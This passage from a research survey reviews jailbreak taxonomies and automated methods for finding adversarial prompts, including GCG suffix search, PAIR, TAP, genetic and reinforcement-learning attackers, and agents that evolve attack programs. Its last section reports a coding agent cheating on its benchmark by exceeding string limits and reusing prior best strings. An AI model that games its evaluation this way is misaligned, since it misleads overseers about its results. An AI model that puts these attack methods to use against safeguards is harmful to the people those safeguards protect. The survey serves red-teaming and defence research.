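*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attacks by mechanism, but lets one attack have several labels. It merges earlier classifications and refines the result with attacks from a student red-teaming challenge, in which people tried to break a model. The scheme has three levels and seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, goal conflict, and data poisoning.

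Several of these have no direct counterpart among the MLCommons families, so a prompt that pleads with the model, for example, would have to go under another heading there. Persuasion has six subdivisions, including appeals to authority, emotional pressure, false urgency and repeating the request. Privilege escalation covers prompts that tell the model it is running in administrator mode, as well as prompts in capital letters that imitate the tone of a command.

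Giarrusso and colleagues treat the distinction between automatic and human-made attacks as a different way of dividing the subject, and concentrate on prompts that people write and can read. This avoids the problem with plain and transfer perturbations, but they therefore give little attention to optimised strings of gibberish, which are among the best-known attacks.

The scheme places "distractor instructions" under cognitive overload, next to "context saturation", which means filling the prompt until it approaches the limit of what the model can take in. It separates distraction from "benign context framing", which belongs to the impersonation family. For example, if a prompt about a museum audit asks about paint because the auditor needs to value a picture, the audit gives the question an innocent reason and the prompt is framing. If the question has nothing to do with the audit, the prompt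 is a distraction.

### Weaknesses on one side, practicalities on the other

Zhou, Sun and Meng object in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* that most surveys describe how attackers build prompts and neglect why the prompts succeed. They classified 43 attack methods from 36 papers twice, by the weakness each one exploits and by what it takes to carry out.

Their technical taxonomy first groups attacks by when the weakness they exploit arises. Two groups exploit weaknesses that arise in training. "Out-of-distribution" attacks use inputs that were rare in the training data, such as less common languages or words drawn in keyboard characters. "Implicit pattern" attacks use human habits that the model has learned, such as staying in a role or deferring to authority. The other two groups exploit weaknesses that arise while the model is running. "Attention dilution" attacks draw the model's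 attention away from the harmful request. "Prefix dependency" attacks use an agreeable opening to elicit a compliant answer, as memory reframing does. Each of the four groups has two or three subtypes, for a total of nine.

The operational taxonomy records whether the attacker sends one query, a sequence or many in parallel, and whether the prompt reads as natural language. It also records whether the attack uses open or closed models, and whether a language model writes the prompts or judges the answers. These details matter in practice because, for example, an attack that relies on a company's closed model to write its prompts can stop working when the company changes that model.

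The two taxonomies overlap more than they appear to. Zhou and colleagues divide implicit-pattern attacks by whether they find a pattern by searching or learn it from examples, and prefix attacks by how much of the model's internals the attacker can see. Both divisions describe the attacker's method rather than the model's weakness, which affects how the technical labels correlate with the operational ones. Across 99 pairs of these labels, search-based attacks tended to be iterative (a correlation of 0.57), and prefix attacks that need the model's internals tended to avoid closed models (−0.53). Both results are unsurprising, since a search usually involves trying something, checking the result and trying again, and closed models don't expose their internals. Zhou and colleagues make much the same point about access, and they present the correlations as tendencies in current research, not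 general laws.

Their definition of attention dilution shows how hard it is to sort by weakness. They multiply two ratios:

dilution = (length of the whole prompt ÷ length of the request) × (attention on the distracting text ÷ attention on the request)

The attack counts as "context extension" if the length ratio dominates and as "context contamination" if the attention ratio dominates. When a paint question of n tokens is placed word for word in an audit of m tokens, the length ratio is (n + m)/n. If the model spreads its attention evenly, the attention ratio is m/n, which is smaller by exactly one. With 10 tokens of question and 390 of audit, the ratios are 40 and 39. A longer audit raises both together, so an annotator can't tell which one dominates without measuring the model's attention, which isn't possible with a closed model.

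### One distraction prompt under six schemes

The museum audit illustrates the kind of attack that Xiao and colleagues generated. The paint question is presented as a side task, and a scripted opening has the target agree and turn to that question. An attacker model wrote and revised the template.

*JailBound* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating jailbreaks, has a category for hybrid attacks alongside its single-tactic ones. Damianakis and Psounis designed their scheme for prompt injections, so for their row the audit goes to an assistant whose operator has forbidden questions about paint. Their six classes cover what an attacker can change while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation, and the form of the response.

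| Scheme | Labels for the museum audit |
|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | one leaf, in either Composition and Ordering or Encoding Abuse |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | distractor instructions, plus context saturation if the audit is very long |
| Zhou and colleagues | search-based implicit pattern (the main label), context extension, prefix dependency |
| Damianakis and Psounis | instruction manipulation, obfuscation, output coercion |
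| *JailBound* | scenario nesting with prefix injection, or hybrid |
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | Carrier: contextual wrapper; Search: target in the loop |

Zhou and colleagues labeled this attack themselves. The labels in the other rows are based on each scheme's written definitions, some of which another reader might apply differently.

The labels from Zhou and colleagues are the most surprising. They group the distraction attack with those that mainly exploit human habits, apparently because it searches for a template, although Xiao and colleagues had told their attacker model to avoid role-play. Zhou and colleagues also label the attack as context extension rather than contamination, yet they explain contamination by citing Shi and colleagues, whose finding inspired the attack.

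The MLCommons rule requires someone to decide which mechanism dominates. The buried question suggests Composition and Ordering. But Maple and colleagues put steering by a fixed opening or ending under Encoding Abuse, and the scripted agreement is that kind of steering. In the ablation by Xiao and colleagues, concealment mattered on LLaMA-2 and redirection on GPT-3.5. If that result holds, the dominant mechanism depends on the target model, so it can't be determined from the prompt alone.

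*JailBound* defines a hybrid as a prompt whose pieces each look harmless alone, so the label doesn't fit the audit, where the plain request in the middle does not look harmless. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s Search label fits the process of searching for a template, but not an attacker who copies the finished template and sends it once.

### One label or several?

Timm and colleagues say attackers usually build a jailbreak from several techniques, which they call primitives. For example, an attacker might use a fictional document with a gap to fill, encode the request, and send a standard follow-up after the model replies. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 injection templates from public benchmarks and found that about 62% belonged to more than one of their six classes. The median template combined two classes and three of the more specific techniques.

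If each prompt gets a single label, the categories add up to 100%, each success counts once, and results can be compared from year to year as long as the definitions stay the same. But a single label leaves out any other mechanisms the prompt uses. Suppose the museum audit is filed under Composition and Ordering but succeeds only because of its scripted opening. The published figures will then show a weakness to hidden requests, and a developer may spend months on the wrong defence. Leaving out prompts with no dominant mechanism is also a problem, because a clever attacker has every reason to write such prompts.

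A hybrid category counts prompts that combine techniques but doesn't record which techniques they combine. An encoded role-play and a flattering distraction would get the same label, though they have nothing else in common. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* has the same problem with its fourth class, "mixed attacks", which covers any prompt that exploits at least two of the three weaknesses in its taxonomy.

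Multiple labels record the techniques a prompt combines, but they don't show which one made it succeed. If role-play and forbidding the model to refuse always appear together in a collection, their labels will have identical success rates. Comparing exact combinations of labels doesn't help much, because the 4,663 templates carried 631 different combinations. That is about seven templates per combination, too few to estimate a success rate. Zhou and colleagues, who use multiple labels and also name a main weakness, concede that nobody has a principled way to divide credit for a success among the techniques. An experimenter can test each technique's effect by removing one at a time, as Xiao and colleagues did. Multiple labels are the better choice for storing a collection because they identify the techniques to remove, and a single label can still be derived from them when a benchmark report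 needs a simple chart.

### Do annotators agree?

The case for single labels rests on the expectation that independent annotators will choose the same leaf. The most informative measurement comes from a scheme with multiple labels. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 injection templates and quote the words behind each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. They compared the two sets with a score called micro-F1:

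micro-F1 = 2 × (labels in common) ÷ (labels from the model + labels from the person)

If the model gives a template three labels and the person gives two of those three, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Over the 300 templates, the score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. When the model labelled another 64 templates twice, the scores between the two runs were 0.99 for the classes and 0.97 for the techniques.

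Those scores are high, but they are easier to reach because one class, instruction manipulation, appears in about 99% of the benchmark templates. An annotator who gave every template only that label would already score about 0.68. The agreement on techniques is more impressive because there are far more ways to disagree.

The scheme's rules probably help because they rely only on the prompt's text, so annotators don't have to guess who wrote it or why. A prompt that claims in ordinary prose to come from the developer is social engineering, while one that makes the same claim with a fake system tag is structural spoofing.

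But the only human in the comparison helped design the scheme and knows where its boundaries are. Zhou and colleagues had three people label each attack independently, but all three were also authors, and they settled disagreements by discussion, so the final labels don't show how often outsiders would have agreed on their own. A fairer way to test the one-leaf rule would be to give outsiders the MLCommons labelling guide and a set of combined jailbreaks of unknown origin, then count how often they chose the same leaf.

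## How do programs search for adversarial prompts?

Programs that write adversarial prompts mostly work by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop that most of these attacks share, in which the program proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the best, and updates the method that generates them. To get past a ban on the word "purple", for example, a program might try ten rewordings of a question about paint, score each by how close the reply comes to naming the colour, and base the next ten on the best two. Human attackers work in much the same way.

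| Method | Propose | Score | Select and update | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | swap one token in a suffix | probability that the reply opens by agreeing | keep the best swap | the target's internals |
| Revision by a model (PAIR) | an attacker model writes a prompt | a judge reads the reply | show the attacker model its failed attempt | text only |
| Tree and graph search (TAP, GAP) | an attacker model writes several variants | a judge rates the variants and the replies | keep the highest-rated branches | text only |
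| Mutation and genetic search (GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN) | alter or combine existing jailbreaks | a judge, or the probability of agreement | keep the best as parents | text only for GPTFuzzer, internals for AutoDAN |
| Reinforcement learning | an attacker model writes many prompts | a judge rates the replies | adjust the attacker model itself | text only |

### One token at a time

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, chosen to make the target likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If x is the request with its suffix, and y is an opening such as "Sure, here is what colour red and blue paint make", the loss to minimise is

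L(x) = −log p(y | x)

The opening repeats the request because a search that aimed only for "Sure" could succeed by appending an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues expected a model that had begun with the full sentence to go on to answer the request. Memory reframing in the distraction attack relies on the same idea.

Testing every token in every position would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate how each possible swap would change the loss. At each step it shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, draws 512 single-token swaps from the shortlists, computes the actual loss for each and keeps the best. After 500 steps it has made the 256,000 queries mentioned earlier.

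The loss doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the suffix is usually gibberish, which makes it easy to detect. In *Graph of Attacks with Pruning*, Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) tried a perplexity filter that flagged every GCG prompt but only 2% of those from TAP, which writes ordinary sentences. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) keeps the greedy selection but uses a diffusion model to guide the search towards coherent text.

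In 2023 GCG found working suffixes for 99% of requests on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that randomness in the method is the likely cause. The set-ups probably differ as well, since Zou and colleagues reported the 88% rate for one suffix shared by 25 requests, rather than a separate suffix for each request.

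Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three newer open models with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests against Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% against Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% against GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to model size, but the models also come from different developers and presumably had different safety training, which may also explain it. The search ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the original GCG budget, so a full search may succeed more often against GPT-OSS-20B.

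*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows a weakness in the loss, which can lead the search to a suffix that gets an agreeable reply without the requested content. A suffix trained on 25 requests got two larger Qwen2.5 models to comply, but their answers were about Marvel characters and fitness tips. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

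### Revision by an attacker model

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) replaced the gradient with a second language model. In their method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply fulfills the attacker's request. If not, the attacker model uses the prompt, the reply and the verdict to write down what to improve, then tries again. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel with at most three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

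On 100 requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2 and never against Claude 2. Successful searches on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. If each of the 52 failed searches used all 90 queries allowed, the total was about 5,818 queries (48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90), or about 121 per success.

PAIR did less well in later tests by Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, which used a different judge and different requests. Its success rate was 30% against GPT-4o-mini and 52.5% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. PAIR's original instructions may be more outdated than its method, since the 2025 attack that puts a long puzzle before the request uses the same kind of loop and worked on commercial reasoning models.

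### Trees and graphs

A PAIR conversation follows a single line of revisions. *Tree of Attacks*, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, introduces TAP, a method that branches into several lines. In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of each remaining prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request, such as a variant of the paint question that is now about wallpaper. Discarding these first saves queries to the target. The program sends the rest to the target, the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the ten best prompts for the next round. TAP runs for at most ten rounds.

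On 50 requests, TAP succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 60% for PAIR. Against GPT-4o, then new, it reached 94% with 16.2 queries on average, and PAIR reached 78% with 40.3. An ablation on GPT-4 Turbo separates the two changes:

| Version | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

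The version without branching was repeated 40 times to compensate for making fewer queries, but it still did much worse. Discarding prompts saved queries and, surprisingly, also raised the success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can otherwise fill all ten surviving places and push out the useful ones.

These counts include only queries to the target. When Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues also counted calls to the attacker model and the judge, TAP averaged between 413 and 586 calls per request, depending on the target. The number of target queries matters to an attacker who is worried about being noticed, but the computing cost depends on all the calls.

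TAP doesn't share information between branches or between requests. GAP, by Schwartz and colleagues, collects successful attempts from all branches and from earlier requests and shows the best of them to the attacker model. Against GPT-3.5, GAP succeeded on 96% of requests with an average of 10.4 queries, compared with 78% and 26.3 queries for TAP. That version of GAP also used a much larger attacker model, but with the same attacker model as TAP it still succeeded on 92%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sharing. GPT-3.5 was an old target by 2025, but GAP also succeeded on every request against two newer small models, Gemma-9B-v2 and Qwen-7B-v2.5.

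### Breeding from human jailbreaks

A program can start with jailbreaks that people have already written instead of asking a model for a prompt from scratch. GPTFuzzer, from 2023, has a language model rewrite, shorten or combine human templates, then repeats the process with the versions that succeed. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that it needs successful jailbreaks to begin with. AutoDAN, also from 2023, starts from a handwritten jailbreak and runs a genetic algorithm, which swaps passages between versions and rewords them. It scores each version by how likely the target model is to begin its reply agreeably, much as GCG does, but its prompts remain readable.

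Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues tested AutoDAN on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Against Llama-2, it succeeded on 9% of HarmBench requests and 96% of AdvBench requests. Against GPT-4o-mini, using prompts carried over from another model, it succeeded on 25% and 70%. The results differ so much between the two sets that an AutoDAN success rate means little unless the test set is named.

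Nasr and colleagues built a more capable version in 2025. A language model proposes the mutations, a critic model returns a score and written comments, and a database stores promising candidates for the next round. The method needs no access to the target's internals. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences they tried it on, mainly in tests of prompt injection.

### Training the attacker

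In PAIR and TAP the attacker model itself never changes, only the conversation it reads. Reinforcement learning changes the model. Several recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker model writes a group of prompts for the same request and a judge gives each one a reward r. The training signal for prompt i is its advantage over the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r)

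Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 prompts, one succeeds and earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them, which is a serious problem early in training, when almost every prompt fails. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) therefore uses imitation learning before the main training.

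In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to attack GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model given instructions but no attack training succeeded on 33% of HarmBench requests with a single prompt. Training raised this to 79.5%, and a version trained to hold conversations of up to five turns reached 91%. The conversational attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three small models not used in its training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that training improved attacks on goals absent from the training data, though it measured success differently.

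Searching for adversarial prompts takes a lot of queries. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained the same Qwen model to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in three separate runs. In each run, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests at each of 24 updates, for a total of 36,864 prompts. Its success rate on the first attempt, measured on 26 other requests, rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%.

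### One request or many?

PAIR and TAP look for a prompt that works on one request, while the distraction search looks for a template that works on any request. GCG can do either. Zou and colleagues made a universal suffix by minimising the total loss over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the previous ones. On Llama-2, the suffix succeeded on 88% of those 25 requests and 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 56% for suffixes tailored to single requests. Perhaps a search over several requests is less likely to get stuck on a poor suffix. Scoring every candidate on all 25 requests takes up to 6.4 million evaluations, which is no more than 25 separate searches would take. Using the finished suffix on another request then takes only one query.

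Too much tuning can make a universal suffix less effective on other models. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even as the loss on the open models kept falling.

Whether a template is cheaper than a fresh search depends on how many requests the attacker has. The distraction search used 2,500 queries, after which its template needs one query per request. For n requests, the cost per request is

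2,500 ÷ n + 1

This falls below 20, roughly what PAIR needs when it succeeds quickly, once n reaches 132 requests (2,500 ÷ 19, rounded up). By the same calculation, the figure for one of Tava's training runs would fall below 20 from 1,941 requests onwards, if the trained attacker made one attempt at each.

The comparison doesn't account for differences in success rate. The best distraction template worked on 46.8% of new requests against GPT-4, so an attacker with n requests needs (2,500 + n) ÷ 0.468n queries per success, which falls below 20 only once n reaches 300. When the template fails on a request, the attacker has nothing else to try, whereas PAIR can keep revising its prompt. However, PAIR's figure of 20 queries is too low, because it leaves out failed searches.

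Ready-made human templates need no search by the attacker, but they did poorly in tests by Chao and colleagues. Ten of the most successful templates from a public website had an average success rate of 20% against GPT-3.5 and 3% against GPT-4, compared with 51% and 48% for PAIR. GAP falls between these two approaches, since it writes a new prompt for each request but reuses what worked on earlier ones.

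### How seeds, attackers and judges bias the search

Search programs seldom find prompts that differ much from their starting material. PAIR's instructions describe logical appeals, claims of authority and role-play, so it is unlikely to produce a prompt that uses a cipher. GPTFuzzer starts from the families its human-written seed prompts belong to. If such a program finds mostly role-play, that may reflect its instructions or seeds more than the target's weaknesses.

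The choice of attacker model matters too. A model that refuses to write attacks is useless as an attacker, but removing a model's safety training doesn't necessarily make it a better one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, with a single prompt per request, a Qwen2.5 model that had lost its refusals succeeded on 25.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 33% for the ordinary version.

The judge may have the largest influence, since a lenient one can mislead a search, as it did in the distraction search. Early GCG studies checked replies against a list of phrases, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces, and counted a reply as a success if it contained none of them. Under this rule, a page of fitness tips counts as a success, and a full answer counts as a failure if it includes the word "illegal". When Tan and colleagues scored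 GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B by a rule of this kind, its success rate was 93.3%, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o was the judge.

Even a small error rate in the judge can produce false successes, because a search makes many attempts and stops at the first apparent success. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as their judge because it wrongly accepted only 7% of the unsuccessful replies in a sample. If every failed attempt had an independent 7% chance of passing, 90 failures would almost certainly include a false success. Plain refusals clearly pass less often than that, since PAIR made up to 9,000 attempts on Claude 2 and recorded no successes. The errors probably occur on replies that comply vaguely or go off topic, which a search that rewards apparent compliance will tend to produce. Nasr and colleagues also warn that attackers can learn to exploit the judge, and they checked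 all their successful attacks by hand.

### Why searches settle on a few patterns

If a judge scores only success, 16 copies of one working trick get the same total as 16 different working tricks. Once a framing starts to work, the program produces more prompts like it, which also succeed, and it drops the alternatives before testing them much. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in evolutionary searches. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw it in their trained attackers, which came to rely on a narrow set of framings.

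To measure the narrowing, Tava used an encoder to compute the average distance between the eight prompts that the attacker wrote for each request. The measure compares this spread before and after training:

retention = total spread of the trained attacker ÷ total spread of the untrained attacker

A value of 1 means no loss. The three runs ended training at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attacker lost 37% to 39% of its spread while becoming far more successful. In two of the runs the spread rose before falling, in one case to 1.66. Near-duplicates also rose from at most 4.5% of the prompts to between 13% and 21%.

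Some of the decline is due to prompt length. The trained attackers wrote longer prompts, and the encoder tends to represent longer prompts more similarly. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, retention was about 0.7.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families by comparing each attack with short descriptions of the families. Hypothetical framing, which covers fiction and thought experiments, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. By the final update, it made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families also had substantial shares. Yet the third run had lost just as much spread as the first. This can happen because spread compares prompts written for the same request, so an attacker that uses one trick per request can still have low spread while using several tricks overall.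 Distances of this kind also depend on wording and topic, as the study of embedded templates showed. Low spread is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many families are left.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because Tava also trained the target to resist the attacks and had no comparison run with a fixed target. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two remedies that encourage variety in individual tokens. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. More varied tokens don't necessarily produce more varied strategies, because a model can word the same story in many ways.

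Training a model against a narrow range of attacks can also leave it vulnerable to other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small model to resist their automated attacker, and the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24% on a collection of old DAN prompts. The researchers suspect that the training attacks had included nothing similar to the DAN prompts.

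### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to stop different kinds of attack from competing with each other. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, sorts prompts into a grid by risk category and attack style. A language model alters prompts from the grid, and each new version replaces the one in its cell only if it works better. Misspelling may be a weaker attack style than role-play, but the best misspelled prompt stays in the grid because it competes only with other misspelled prompts in the same risk category. Researchers call this a quality-diversity search.

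*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original for storing only one prompt in each cell, which limits variety within a style, and for relying on slow pairwise comparisons. Later versions added numerical scores and a memory of earlier prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains an attacker model for both quality and diversity, so the result is a prompt generator and not just a collection of prompts. Tava notes that other projects reward an attacker directly for prompts that differ from its past attempts.

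Variety may also make the search more effective. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues found that TAP's scores tend to jump straight from 1 to 10, without intermediate scores to show that a prompt is improving. If so, the scores give little guidance for revising a prompt, and it is better to try something new. That would explain why Chao and colleagues had better results from many short conversations than from a few long ones, and why TAP did so much worse without branching. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues propose having the attacker model write a prompt as unlike its predecessors as possible, then try a few close variants that disguise sensitive words. Their method succeeded on 87% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 30% for PAIR and 17% for TAP. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because they designed the judge themselves and it agreed with human readers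 85% of the time.

A grid can only preserve kinds of attack that someone thought to include. Two 2026 projects on evolutionary search try to work without a grid. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) separates the population of prompts into species so that the search doesn't converge on a single type of attack. *Incremental Speciation* forms its species from the text of the prompts, with no preset categories, which leaves room for kinds of attack that nobody had listed. But two role-plays with different characters and settings might end up in separate species even if they work on the target in the same way, so counting species could overstate how many weaknesses the search had found.

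## Can programs find new attack strategies?

The search programs described so far look for prompts using methods that people designed. Since 2024, researchers have also built systems meant to discover such methods. Whether they succeed depends on whether a discovery means a new wording, a new strategy or a new search algorithm, and each needs different evidence.

| Discovery | Example with the paint question | Evidence that it is new |
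|---|---|---|
| Wording | the art teacher's letter becomes a note from a grandparent | the text differs from earlier prompts |
| Strategy | a way of getting the answer that belongs to no known family | no published attack uses it, and it still works without the parts borrowed from published attacks |
| Search algorithm | a better rule for choosing which tokens to swap | it beats well-tuned existing algorithms on targets that played no part in its development, and contains an idea that they lack |

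New wording is the easiest kind of novelty to produce. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) counts a prompt as novel if an encoder rates its similarity to every prompt from the program's last three rounds below 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. A trick that is years old passes this test if the program hasn't used it recently. It is much harder to show that a strategy is new. An attacker model's pre-training data probably included descriptions of published jailbreaks, so even a program that starts with an empty library may be reproducing known attacks instead of inventing new ones.

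### A library of strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. The program first lets an attacker model try any approach, and logs each prompt, reply and score. It then draws pairs of records from the log. If one prompt scored higher, a second model names and describes what that prompt did differently, and stores this in a library with an example. The second model also sees the names already in the library, so that it doesn't store the same strategy twice.

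The program files each strategy under the reply that the weaker prompt received. When the target sends a new reply, such as a refusal to discuss paint because of the fumes, the program finds the most similar stored replies and picks the strategies that raised the score most after them. If the library holds only strategies that scored badly, the program instructs the attacker model to avoid them and generate a different one.

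The method succeeded 88.5% of the time against a GPT-4 model from November 2023. On HarmBench, its average success rate was 74.3% higher than that of Rainbow Teaming, the next best method. When Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from academic papers to the library, success against the GPT-4 model rose to 93.4%, which suggests the program hadn't found equivalents of all the strategies people had already devised.

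The paper's definition of a strategy is also broad. It covers a lucky rewording as well as a new idea, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The paper credits the program with discovering one strategy that combines an expert's endorsement with customer testimonials. The combination may be new, but appeals to authority are a standard form of persuasion.

### Templates from condensed attacks

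UniAttack, described in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026), builds on published attacks. It starts with at least three, aimed at different safeguards: input filters, safety training and output checks. A language model condenses each attack into a one-sentence "feature", which the program keeps only if it achieves at least half the original attack's success rate. The model then combines several features into a fixed template, and the program keeps the template only if it beats every attack that went into it.

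On 520 requests, UniAttack's templates succeeded 87.17% of the time on average against eight models with safeguards, while four older methods, including PAIR, averaged between 24.99% and 52.95%. Wang and colleagues report this as an improvement of 64.63% to 248.82%, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 34 to 62 percentage points. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest target, UniAttack succeeded 35.57% of the time and PAIR, the best of the older methods, succeeded 2.11% of the time.

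PAIR may have been a weak baseline in these tests. It succeeded on only 29% of requests against a version of Llama 3 without safety training, while UniAttack succeeded on 62.3% even with both its main components removed. A model that seldom refuses should be easy for any attack, so PAIR must have failed for some reason other than refusals, perhaps because its prompts drifted away from the request.

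The comparison of call counts is also lopsided. Wang and colleagues report 2.81 calls per success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 1 ÷ 0.3557. Their count therefore leaves out the work of building the templates, whereas PAIR's count includes its search. UniAttack produces new wordings and new combinations, but its output is again a library of fixed templates.

### Letting an agent rewrite the attack

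Gautam and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for distinguishing these kinds of discovery. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short program containing nine known attack techniques. In each round, the agent edited the program, ran it for five minutes against GPT-4.1, and kept the edit if it raised a combined score for success, variety, novelty and coverage. They ran three 30-round versions of the experiment, which differed only in what the agent could edit.

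| What the agent could edit | Average success, rounds 18 to 30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as how often to use each technique | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers, plus descriptions of new techniques | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

With full freedom, the agent wrote eight new prompt builders that dress the request up as an institutional document, such as a peer review or sworn testimony. It also made the program choose the disguise based on the type of request. Tuning alone wasn't enough to get these results. Each builder combines two or more techniques, so the experiment shows that combining and organising known tricks helps, but it doesn't establish that the agent found a new one. The best rounds of the two freer versions were almost equal, so full freedom mostly made high success more consistent. Gautam and colleagues report only one run per version, so chance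 may account for part of the difference.

In *RedDarwin* (October 2026), Ma, Wu and colleagues turned 47 published attacks into programs that an agent could revise one at a time, combine in pairs or use as background for inventing new ones. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3% on the four models used for development. Combined attacks beat the better of the two attacks they combined by an average of 10.7 points. The ten new attacks had an average success rate of 83.2%.

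That last figure is weaker evidence of new strategies than it appears, because the agent had access to the whole collection and a record of past failures when it invented them. The inventions also transferred less well. On 50 new requests and seven models, the three best inventions averaged about 72%, compared with 85% for the three best combinations. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not used in development, those three inventions averaged 23%, while the five best published attacks averaged 46% without any revision. The agent had apparently fitted its inventions closely to the models used in development.

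Ma and colleagues also tested how much an agent depends on the library. They gave an agent running Kimi K3 ten queries for each of 20 requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded on 5 requests with no library, 10 with the published attacks and 15 when the evolved attacks were added. An agent running Grok 4.6 went from 6 without a library to 10 with the full one. The numbers are small, but both agents did better with the library.

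### Programs that write search algorithms

In *Claudini* (March 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues set coding agents to work on the search algorithm itself, concentrating on white-box attacks in the style of GCG. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 published algorithms with their results, a scoring program and a fixed computing budget for each trial. It read the results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one. The algorithms produced all the attack strings, and each new algorithm joined the library.

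The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In two independent runs, the best algorithms succeeded on 75% and 80% of these requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm.

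Success here means the filter returned a "safe" verdict. No model answered the requests, and a real attacker would still have to get past the safety training of the model the filter protects. Panfilov and colleagues also picked the best algorithm from each run by its score on the same 40 requests, which inflates the result a little. This selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 32 requests and 19.

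Testing on new requests mattered because an algorithm developed on one request can easily overfit to it. The best existing algorithm reached a loss of 0.02 on the development request but 0.91 on the new ones, while the agent's best reached 0.13 and 0.23. Testing on new requests also exposed cheating late in one run, when the agent began to lengthen the string past the limit, look for lucky starting points and start each search from the previous best string. These tricks lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new ones.

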